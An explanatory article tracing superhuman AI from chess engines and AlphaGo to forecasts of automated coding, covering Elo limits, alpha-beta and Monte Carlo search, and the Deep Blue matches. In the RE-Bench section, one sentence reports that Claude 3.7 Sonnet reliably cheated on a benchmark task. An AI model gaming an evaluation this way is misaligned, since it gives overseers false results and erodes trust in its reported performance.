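# Superhuman AI in Chess, Go and Programming: The Record and the Forecasts

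## What counts as superhuman in a game and in programming

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best human under stated conditions, such as a time limit. Chess programs passed the best human players in the 1990s and 2000s, Go programs did so in 2016 and 2017, and AI systems beat the best people at programming contests in 2026. Whether AI will soon be superhuman at programming as a whole is an open question, and people who ask it often mean different things.

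The rules of chess fix what a win is, so a program that beats the world champion over enough games is superhuman at chess, whatever anyone thinks of its style. Programming has no final score of this kind. Programmers solve timed puzzles, but they also repair old code, work out what a customer wants, and keep systems of half a million lines running for years. A machine could be better than anyone at the puzzles and still be very poor at the rest of the work.

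### Elo ratings and what they can compare

Chess players and chess programs both get their ratings from a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has Rb, then A's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so E is the number of points A should average per game. Equal ratings give 0.5. The 400 and the base of 10 are conventions (Holý and Černý, 2026, *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*), and so is the rating at which new players start.

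If A is rated 750 points higher, the exponent is −750/400, or −1.875, and 10 to that power is about 0.0133. Dividing 1 by 1.0133 gives A an expected score of 0.987. Over a hundred games, A should drop little more than one point, which could mean 97 wins and three draws.

After each game the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 10, the usual value for strong players, A gains 0.13 points for a win and loses 9.87 for a defeat. Instead of the formula, the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a rounded table that gives an expected score of 1.0 for any gap above 735 points, so a top grandmaster gains nothing by beating someone that far below.

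This makes very large gaps hard to measure. A lead of 900 points gives an expected score of 0.994, against 0.987 for a lead of 750, a difference of less than one point in a hundred games. Games against humans can show that a program is far stronger, but they are a poor way to measure by how much. Testers rate chess programs (usually called engines) mainly by playing them against each other.

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was rated 2840 in May 2026, according to Chess.com's *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). The engine Stockfish 17.1 was rated about 3600 on one list. The difference of about 760 points doesn't measure the engine's lead, because the two ratings come from separate pools of games and have no common scale.

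Even two engine lists can give the same engine different ratings. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, noted that Stockfish 17.1 was rated near 3800 in blitz (very fast games) and 3600 in rapid, and concluded that at least one figure had to be wrong. John Kominek, who runs engine experiments as a hobby, replied that both were fine because the lists are unconnected pools and each ranks its own members accurately. The lists that Banks (2026) posted in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* support his explanation. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on one and 3829 on another, but it leads the engine Dragon 3.3 by 95 points on both.

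Kominek also described an experiment that produced misleading ratings. Above a certain amount of thinking per move, he had each version of Stockfish play only against itself, with one side given more time than the other. The ratings of two older versions rose above 4000, while those of newer versions levelled off around 3600. Kominek had no doubt that a newer version would easily beat an older one in a direct match. The older versions got higher ratings because they were better at beating weaker copies of themselves.

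Elo ratings also assume that one number can describe a player's strength. That assumption fails if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) that when such cycles are possible, the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom. Chess engines are still superhuman, since they beat humans, but "superhuman by 760 points" is not a measurement of how much stronger they are.

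### How game programs and coding systems work

A chess program works with a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. With 30 legal moves per position, two moves by each side produce 810,000 lines of play. Looking ahead through this tree before choosing a move is called search. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops partway and uses an evaluation function to score the position it has reached without looking further ahead.

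Programmers used to write evaluation functions by hand, with rules such as nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. The leading engines now use a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers that training tunes on examples. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn reward. Winning a game can serve as the reward, and a program can generate as many games as needed by playing copies of itself, a method called self-play.

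A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Program code is text, so a language model can write it. Developers can train the model further with reinforcement learning by rewarding code that passes automatic tests. A coding agent is a language model that can also read and edit files, run programs and react to the results over many steps, much as a human programmer does.

Game engines and language models both improve with more test-time compute, which is the computation spent solving a problem rather than training. A chess engine uses it to search deeper. A language model can reason for longer, or write fifty solutions and submit the best one. Any claim of superhuman performance should include the amount used, just as a chess result comes with a time limit.

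### What "superhuman programming" can mean

Superhuman programming is most like superhuman chess when it means winning contests. In competitive programming, entrants solve short, fully specified problems within a time limit. A judging program runs each solution against tests, and whoever finishes at the top of the scoreboard wins.

In a broader sense, an AI is superhuman if it solves self-contained tasks better than an expert does. RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks from the evaluation group METR, is a good example because its tasks are scored automatically and human experts have attempted them all. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because models could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. On the remaining five, the median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after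 eight, and they put the best human at about 1.5. An AI that reached 1.5 would be superhuman, or nearly so, on those tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected such an AI to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour jobs.

*Timelines Forecast* accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and is mainly about a much more demanding milestone called the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* briefly defines this as an AI that does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's numerical criteria, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must, on average, complete coding tasks at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer.

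For a company with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 agents. A job that takes the best engineer a 40-hour week would take an agent 80 minutes. With 6,000 agents each working 30 times as fast, the company has the equivalent of 180,000 copies of its best engineer, using a twentieth of its computing budget. The speed refers to finished tasks, so an agent that writes code 30 times faster but has to redo everything does not qualify. The agents must also handle coding in any field that the company's human researchers know. The definition does not cover deciding which experiments are worth running.

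These thresholds are high. An AI that did every coding task better than the best engineer and ten times faster would be superhuman in the ordinary sense, but it would not qualify as a "superhuman coder". The factor of 30 is a choice and doesn't mark a natural boundary.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later moved to a weaker milestone. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes this as an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. More precisely, an AI qualifies if a project with the AI and no human coders moves as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI, while using at most 5% of its computing power for the AI coders.

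The Automated Coder differs from the superhuman coder in three ways, so a forecast date for one can't be used for the other. It has to match the output of the existing staff, but it doesn't need 30 times the speed or headcount. It doesn't have to beat the best engineer at any particular task, because a large volume of decent work can make up for the lack of exceptional work. And humans might still be useful after it arrives, since a company with both could outpace a company with either alone.

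Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a superhuman AI researcher must qualify as an Automated Coder and also match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher. Research taste means skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The AI gets 1% of the company's compute for the research taste requirement, less than the coders get, because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments. The older definition in AI 2027 was harder to meet because it again required large numbers of copies working much faster than people.

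The gap between coding and research matters because faster coding only makes experiments quicker to build. The experiments still take computing time to run, and someone still has to choose them. In the AI Futures Project's model, further gains in coding matter less and less once coding is automated, because there isn't enough compute for experiments.

### Two test cases

A system that wins every programming contest but cannot maintain a large codebase would be superhuman at competitive programming. It might also beat experts at many self-contained tasks. But it would not be a superhuman coder, and almost certainly not an Automated Coder, because an AI company's software is a large codebase that must be maintained.

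Lifland and Jurkovic described increasingly difficult work that a superhuman programming system would have to do. At the first level, the AI completes month-long projects that change up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and ready-made tests. At the second, it changes more than 20,000 lines in codebases of over 500,000 lines. It then has to work without ready-made tests and from only a vague description of what to build. The levels after that involve several codebases that depend on each other, and then the projects of a leading AI company. A contest problem has clear instructions, an automatic judge and no old code, so winning contests is little evidence that an AI can do the harder work.

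Nobody had a good measure of the distances between them either. Lifland's median estimate for the step to working without supplied tests was 6 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% range from under one month to 45 months. Jurkovic's median was 3 months, and a group of professional forecasters had a median of 18 months.

A system that is no better than a good engineer at anything, but a hundred times cheaper, would not beat a champion or top expert on a single attempt. On some tasks, though, its low cost could improve results by allowing many attempts. If it solves a hard problem 3% of the time and its attempts are independent, a hundred attempts will include at least one success about 95% of the time. An automatic test can then pick out the successful program. Without a reliable test, someone has to read a hundred programs to find it. Even with a test, the 95% figure is optimistic,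 because real attempts tend to share the same mistakes.

This system is not a superhuman coder, because each agent would have to be 30 times faster than the best engineer, and being cheap does not make an agent faster. It could well be an Automated Coder. If 5% of a company's compute cost as much as it pays its engineers, the company could run a hundred such agents for every engineer. It would probably rather lose the engineers than the agents, unless its progress depended on a few problems that only its best people could solve. The system is not described as having research taste, so there is no basis for calling it a superhuman AI researcher.

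Chess has no counterpart to this second case. A hundred copies of a decent club player consulting over one board would still lose to Carlsen, but a hundred decent engineers can write much more software than a single brilliant engineer.

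## Chess: programs against human champions

Shannon (1950) published a plan for a chess program, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, before any computer could play the game. He began by ruling out perfect play. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves in a typical game, there are some 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that checked a million lines per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

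The machine therefore needs an evaluation function. Shannon's sample formula counted the pieces, subtracted half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. He saw that such a formula fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula scores White as a queen ahead.

Shannon described two ways for a chess program to search. A type A program follows every legal move to a fixed depth. A type B program follows only the promising moves, but continues each line until no capture or threat is pending. Shannon considered type A slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, so even at a million positions per second the machine would take over 16 minutes per move. He preferred type B, which is closer to how people play. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked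 chess masters to think aloud, and one considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was the more popular approach until the 1970s, when type A programs became stronger. Computers had become faster, and programmers had alpha-beta pruning, which Shannon lacked. It gives the same answer as a full search while skipping most of the positions.

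### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Shannon's own example is small enough to work through by hand. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine final positions, called leaves. High scores favour White. Suppose the leaves have these scores:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +5 | −7 |
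| C | +3, −6, −2 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum of its row. White then chooses A, the move with the highest value. This procedure is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the leaves in the same way, taking the minimum on Black's turns and the maximum on White's.

Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions a program has to score by keeping track of the best result White can already guarantee. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that White can be sure of +1. The first reply to B scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less there, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores +3, so C might still be better than A. The second scores −6, which rules C out, and the program skips the third. It chooses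 A, as a full search would, after scoring six leaves instead of nine.

In deeper trees the program keeps two numbers. Alpha is the minimum score White is already guaranteed, and beta is the maximum score Black already has to allow. When alpha reaches or passes beta, the program stops searching that branch.

The saving depends on the order of moves. If the program had tried −6 first among the replies to C, it would have needed only five leaves. If it had started with B and left Black's best replies until last, it would have needed all nine. For w moves per position and a depth of d plies (a ply is one move by one side), the smallest possible number of leaves is

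w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean half of d, rounded up and rounded down. The Chessprogramming wiki traces the result to Michael Levin in 1961. For the small tree it gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With 35 moves per position and a depth of 4, a full search has 35⁴ = 1,500,625 leaves, and the best case is 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449. At depth 8 the best case is about 3 million, so a program with perfect move ordering can look twice as far ahead for only twice the work of the full search at depth 4.

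Under the same formula, Shannon's objection to type A no longer holds. With 30 possible moves per position, his search of three moves by each side needs about 54,000 leaves in the best case. His imagined machine could score them in about a twentieth of a second.

No program can order its moves perfectly, since it would have to know the best moves before searching for them. But it can search to a shallow depth first, then a little deeper each time, starting with the move that came out best in the previous search. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested how well this works in three tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In the deeply searched parts of the tree, when a branch could be cut off, the first move tried was enough to do so over 90% of the time. Earlier measurements found that chess programs searched trees between 1.2 and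 2.2 times the minimum size.

Plaat and colleagues also showed that the usual minimum for the size of a search is not quite the true minimum. Two moves may both justify a cutoff, but one may need a much smaller search to prove it. Programs stopped at the first such move they found, so they still had some room to improve.

### From club player to grandmaster

In 1967, Mac Hack VI, written by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, became the first program to play people in a chess tournament. It earned a rating of 1400, about the level of a good high-school player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*.

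A year later David Levy, an International Master, one step below grandmaster, bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program running on a mainframe, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts. But he drew the first game and lost the fourth, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In 1976 Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong player, had written that a program could win a game against a master only if the master made a once-in-a-year blunder, perhaps while drunk and playing 50 games at once. Lichess's *Computer chess* quotes this claim, which proved wrong about two years later.

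During the 1970s programmers found that playing strength rose almost linearly with search depth. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) wrote in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that each extra ply added about 200 rating points and, with alpha-beta, required searching about six times as many positions. Northwestern's programs passed a rating of 2000 in 1979, and Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, passed 2200 in 1983.

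Searching to a fixed depth causes a problem called the horizon effect. If a program searches eight plies and wins a knight on the eighth, it will head for that position even if the opponent recaptures on the ninth. It may also give up pawns one after another to push an unavoidable loss beyond its search depth. Programmers reduced the effect by continuing the search through captures until the position was quiet, as Shannon had recommended for type B. Hsu's team added singular extensions, which search deeper wherever one side has only one good reply. The successful programs were therefore type A with a good deal of type B added.

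Hsu and three fellow graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought around a chess chip he had designed. In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov, the world champion, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied. Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a tournament in California. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50% in ten tournament-speed games against grandmasters and had a US rating of 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range.

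Deep Thought was still much weaker than the best human players in October 1989, when an experimental version that searched over two million positions per second lost two games to Kasparov. He said afterwards that both games had gone as he intended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer--Twice* (1989).

Hsu and colleagues expected the next machine to play in 1992 and to search about a billion positions per second. They thought the extra speed alone might make it stronger than Kasparov. Their machine played him again in 1996, four years later than planned, and searched about 100 million positions per second.

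### Kasparov against Deep Blue

By then the team was at IBM and the machine was called Deep Blue. It won the first game of a six-game match against Kasparov on 10 February 1996. No reigning world champion had lost a game to a computer in a tournament setting before, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. Kasparov won three of the next five games, drew the other two, and took the match 4–2.

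IBM rebuilt Deep Blue for a rematch with Kasparov in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. After three draws, he lost the sixth in 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match at tournament speed.

The 1997 machine was a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 chess chips, 16 on each node. Its designers gave its average speed as 200 million positions per second in slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. In their later paper *Deep Blue* (2002), Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu put the average during the match at 126 million.

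Besides being faster, Deep Blue evaluated positions in more detail than Deep Thought. Deep Thought's evaluation function had about 120 adjustable numbers, which its builders tuned automatically by comparing its choices with the moves in 900 master games. Deep Blue's had about 8,000 features, and the team set most of their weights by hand. According to the design slides, it was meant to have a term for every idea in chess books and one for every known weakness of computers. Because the evaluation ran on the chip, the extra detail did not have to slow the search much.

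*Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists the weaknesses that grandmasters were exploiting at the time, and one example shows why search could not fix them. White pawns on f6, g5 and h4 shut in a black bishop on h8. A simple material count gives the bishop its full three points, although it may never move again. A twelve-ply search won't reveal the problem, because nothing happens to the bishop in that span, so the evaluation function has to include a penalty for trapped pieces. Programs used search for what would happen soon and hand-tuned features for advantages that might take 30 moves to matter.

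The dispute over the match began with the second game. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that left Kasparov with no active play. Müller and Schaeffer note that programs of that era would rarely give up even a pawn for a better position. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened. He was also upset to learn that he had resigned a position that analysts thought he could have drawn. The encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* records that he accused IBM of cheating. IBM denied it and later published the machine's logs, but turned down a rematch and retired Deep Blue. No evidence of human interference has emerged.

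A different objection is that Deep Blue won but wasn't the better player. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, argues this in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book. While preparing for his own match against a program, he went through the 1997 games on a laptop with Fritz, a commercial program. Fritz picked Deep Blue's move nine times out of ten when the choice depended on calculation, but Kramnik usually thought Fritz's move slightly better when it depended on positional judgement. He concluded that Kasparov had been a much stronger player than Deep Blue and had lost his nerve.

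His comparison is one player's recollection, and it used a program several years newer than Deep Blue. But the match was too short to show that he is wrong. If two equal players draw half their games, each will win a six-game match about 39% of the time, and a player who is 100 Elo points weaker will still win about one in ten. The 1997 result established that a computer could beat the world champion in a match, but not that Deep Blue was superhuman, in the sense of being reliably better than the best human.

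### When humans could no longer compete

The matches of the next nine years did more to settle that. In this table the human's score comes first.

| Year | Human | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
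| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

For six years after Deep Blue, the best humans drew with programs that ran on ordinary commercial computers. Then, in London in 2005, Hydra, a cluster with special-purpose chess hardware, won five games and drew one against Michael Adams, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world. If two equal players drew half their games, a given player would score at least that well in about three of every thousand six-game matches.

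Kramnik's 4–2 loss in 2006 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the same assumptions, if two players were equal, a particular one of them would win by at least that margin about 19% of the time, and Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a mate in one move. But the conditions suited him, since he had received a copy of the program to study beforehand and could see its stored opening moves during play.

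No world champion has played a serious match on equal terms against a leading program since then. In some later matches, the human received a head start. In 2007 the program Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each game a pawn down, and won 5½–2½. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires, a performance rating of about 2900. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions per second, thousands of times fewer than Deep Blue. The result showed that strong chess no longer required a supercomputer, though it did not prove that a phone could beat the world champion, because the opponents were not among the world's best players.

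Three dates in this history often get run together:

- **The first win in a single game.** Deep Thought beat a leading grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1996, both at tournament speed. In faster games it came sooner, since the program Chess Genius beat Kasparov at 25 minutes a side in 1994.
- **The first match win over a champion.** This was Deep Blue's victory in May 1997.
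- **The point after which no human could compete.** This has no exact date. Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in Bilbao in November 2005 is usually given as the last by a human against a top program under normal tournament conditions. Kramnik puts the end of any human chance at around 2010.

Programs took roughly a decade to go from their first win over a champion to clear superiority. Kramnik recalls that humans and machines were close in strength for 10 to 15 years. Dating superhuman chess to 1997 relies on a match that the human might well have won.

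### Stockfish and the strength of engines now

Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, is the leading example of the engines that came next. For its first 12 years, it combined alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation function, as Deep Blue had. To improve either part, a volunteer would propose a change, donated computers would play thousands of games between the old and new versions, and the project would keep the change if the new version won enough of them.

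In 2018 AlphaZero, which had learned chess from self-play, played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest, according to Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*. A learned evaluation could evidently be better than one written by hand. But AlphaZero's network was large and needed specialised processors, whereas an alpha-beta engine has to score millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor.

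In August 2020, Stockfish adopted NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a network design that Yu Nasu had developed for shogi, or Japanese chess. The network's input is a list of about 41,000 true-or-false statements for each side, each of the form "my king is on this square and that piece is on that one". Only about 30 of them are true at any time.

The first layer is by far the largest, and it adds up one stored row of numbers for each true fact. Most moves change only two or three facts, so the engine can usually update the sum by subtracting the rows for facts that are no longer true and adding the rows for new ones. A king move changes all the facts for that side, so the engine has to recompute that side's sum from scratch. The remaining layers are tiny. The whole calculation is slower than the old formula but fast enough for an ordinary processor.

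The developers trained the first networks on positions that Stockfish had already scored by searching several plies ahead. The network learned to estimate the result of a short search without running one, so the engine could start its own search from better estimates. In the project's tests, the change raised the engine's rating by a little under 100 points, even though the engine examined fewer positions per second. Stockfish at first kept its old hand-written evaluation alongside the network, and version 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without it.

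The search is still alpha-beta, with heavy selective pruning, but the developers gave up Deep Blue's human chess knowledge, the thousands of features that experts had named and weighted.

Engine ratings can't show how strong engines now are in human terms, but they may have a ceiling. The blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) argued that a slightly randomised version of a top engine would probably draw often enough to score 10 to 15% against any opponent, even a perfect one. Perfect play would then rate about 3500 to 3600 on a list that rated the best engines of 2017 at about 3200. This estimate depends on a guess about the drawing rate. Today's lists include higher ratings, but they don't disprove the estimate because the scales differ. If it is roughly right, engines' results can improve only a little, however much their analysis improves.

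### Humans with engines

For at least some years after humans had lost to engines, a human working with an engine could still beat an engine working alone. People often cite this as a reason to expect experts to stay useful alongside AI.

The idea of pairing a player with a computer is older than Deep Blue's victory. According to Hsu and colleagues, the grandmaster Kevin Spraggett used Deep Thought as an assistant to prepare for a world championship qualifying match against Artur Yusupov, with no visible effect on the result. In 1998 Kasparov and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer during play. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, so the computers seem to have cancelled his advantage in tactics. Because both sides had computer help, the match doesn't show whether a human-computer team beats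 an engine.

The better evidence comes from "freestyle" tournaments, where entrants could use any mix of people and machines. In the first large one, in 2005, Hydra failed to reach the quarter-finals in the same month that it decisively beat Adams. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran several engines on ordinary computers and were good at deciding which one to trust and which lines to examine further. In a 2014 freestyle event, human-engine teams reportedly still outscored engines playing alone by 53½ points to 42.

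Freestyle tournaments did not isolate what the human contributed. A fair test would use the same engine and hardware, with and without a person, over hundreds of games. In these events, teams chose their own engines, often ran several at once, and prepared their openings carefully. A second engine and a better opening file would also have helped a machine playing without a human. The events were also small, and people who entered as a team were probably more skilled at computer chess than people who left an engine running.

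The most recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. Nearly every game in its world championship finals now ends in a draw. If a skilled human could still improve much on a good engine's choices, the best players should win more often. But a small human contribution wouldn't show in the results, because a slightly better move won't win the game if the opponent's engine can still draw.

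Human-engine teams probably kept some advantage over engines alone from the late 1990s until the early or middle 2010s. That is 15 years or more after Deep Blue's victory, but perhaps only five to ten years after the best unaided humans lost any real chance against engines. The end date is uncertain by several years, and some of the advantage may always have come from extra computers.

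## Go: programs against human champions

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the best Go programs still lost easily to decent amateurs. Twenty years later, a program beat the world's top-ranked Go player 3–0. Its method replaced the two main parts of a chess engine, the alpha-beta search and the hand-written evaluation function.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. White moves second and gets a bonus, usually 7.5 points in the matches described here. The half point rules out draws.

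### Why the chess method failed

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. With perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search eight plies deep has to score about 3 million leaves in chess and 7.8 billion in Go. At its average speed against Kasparov, Deep Blue would have needed a fortieth of a second for the chess search and about a minute for the Go search.

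A program can spend a minute per move in a tournament, so the number of moves can't be the whole explanation. But good move ordering depends on a good evaluation function, and Go programs had none. Counting pieces gives a chess program a usable first estimate, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, which may stay unsettled for a hundred moves. A lead in territory often comes with a weaker position elsewhere. The best hand-written evaluation functions judged positions at a beginner's level, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a review by researchers in the field. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, makes the stronger claim that nobody found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn the knowledge.

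Strong players couldn't supply rules for choosing moves either. Michael Redmond, an American professional in Japan, said he was often sure a move was right but couldn't explain how he knew. Programmers in the 1980s and 1990s tried splitting the board into zones and matching each zone against stored patterns. Their programs reached a modest amateur level, and by 2004 progress had stalled.

### Monte Carlo tree search

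In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a way to do without an evaluation function, and his program Crazy Stone began winning computer tournaments. To judge a position, the program plays many games from it to the end, choosing random legal moves for both sides, and uses the rules to determine who won each one. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and random games after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The example comes from Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on a rival program, Fuego.

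Coulom combined these random games with a tree that grows unevenly, so that the program spends most of its effort on moves that have done well so far. Monte Carlo tree search, as he named it, repeats four steps:

1. **Descent.** Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves down to the edge of the tree.
2. **Roll-out.** From there, play random or nearly random moves to the end of the game.
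3. **Update.** Add the result to the win and visit counts of every position passed on the way down.
4. **Growth.** Add one new position to the tree.

The descent needs a rule for what counts as promising. A program that always took the highest win rate might abandon a good move after one unlucky roll-out. The standard early rule, called UCT, gives each move the score

W/N + C √(ln T / N)

where N is the number of visits to the move, W is its number of wins, T is the total number of visits to the position and C is a constant. The first term is the win rate. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the program visits the move more often. With a large enough C and unlimited time the search converges on perfect play, though *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* warns that this may take very long.

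When time runs out, programs choose the move with the most wins or the most visits, not the highest win rate, because a high rate may come from only a few tries. A move that won 65,000 of 100,000 tries (65%) is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10 (70%).

Random games are a crude guide to who is winning. In a capturing race, where two groups each try to surround the other first, the result may depend on one exact sequence of moves, which random play rarely finds. Crazy Stone lost the final of a 2014 computer tournament in Tokyo after misjudging such a race. It counted a doomed group as safe, and its estimate of its winning chances rose above 60% while it was losing. Programmers made the games less random by favouring obvious captures and defences, which helped somewhat.

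### Handicap games and forecasts

A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board to make the contest even. The size of this handicap roughly shows how far programs were behind their human opponents. The programs won all the games in this table, which were played on the full-sized board.

| Year | Program | Professional | Program's handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim | 9 stones |
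| 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-hsun | 7 stones |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya | 4 stones |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | 4 stones |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda | 4 stones |

In August 2009, Fuego beat Chou without a handicap on a 9-by-9 board, the size beginners use. On the full board, the handicap fell from nine stones to four in four years and then stayed there.

Forecasts made around then were cautious. In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues rated full-board programs as strong amateurs, noted that progress had slowed, and expected programs to match the best professionals "eventually". Coulom, asked that March when a machine would win without a handicap, guessed ten years and added that he didn't like making predictions. A machine did so 19 months later. According to the blog post *Notch one more for computers*, the New York Times suggested in 1997 that such a win might be a hundred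 years or more away.

In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, also expected a program to beat the top humans within about ten years. He was right about the timing, but he wrongly expected the program to use alpha-beta search and thought Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant part.

Coulom knew the field as well as anyone, and his guess was reasonable given that the method's progress had levelled off. But he could not have taken into account a result that came months later. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, groups at DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh had by February 2015 trained neural networks to predict the moves of expert players.

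### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo by adding neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. One kind of network suggests moves to examine, and another estimates who is winning. The version Silver and colleagues described in 2016 was trained in three stages.

The first stage produced a policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. DeepMind trained it to predict the move the human had played in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server. It was right 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much simpler policy for roll-outs, which was right only 24% of the time but took two microseconds per move instead of three milliseconds.

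In the second stage, a copy of the policy network improved through self-play, with wins as the reward. It played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself in one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The improved network won over 80% of its games against the original. Without using search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

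The third stage produced the value network, which estimates the winner from a position. The team first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network can score well by recognising the game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on only one position from each. The two errors were then nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

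The search joins these parts. Each time it descends the tree, it takes the move a that has the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position, a is a move, and Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that went through that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of visits to it so far, and the total counts visits to all moves from that position. The constant c, which AlphaGo set to 5, controls how much the search explores.

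Suppose a position has three possible moves and the search has visited it 100 times:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.6 × 10/71 = 0.423 | 0.523 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.15 | 5 × 0.3 × 10/26 = 0.577 | 0.727 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.10 | 5 × 0.1 × 10/6 = 0.833 | 0.733 |

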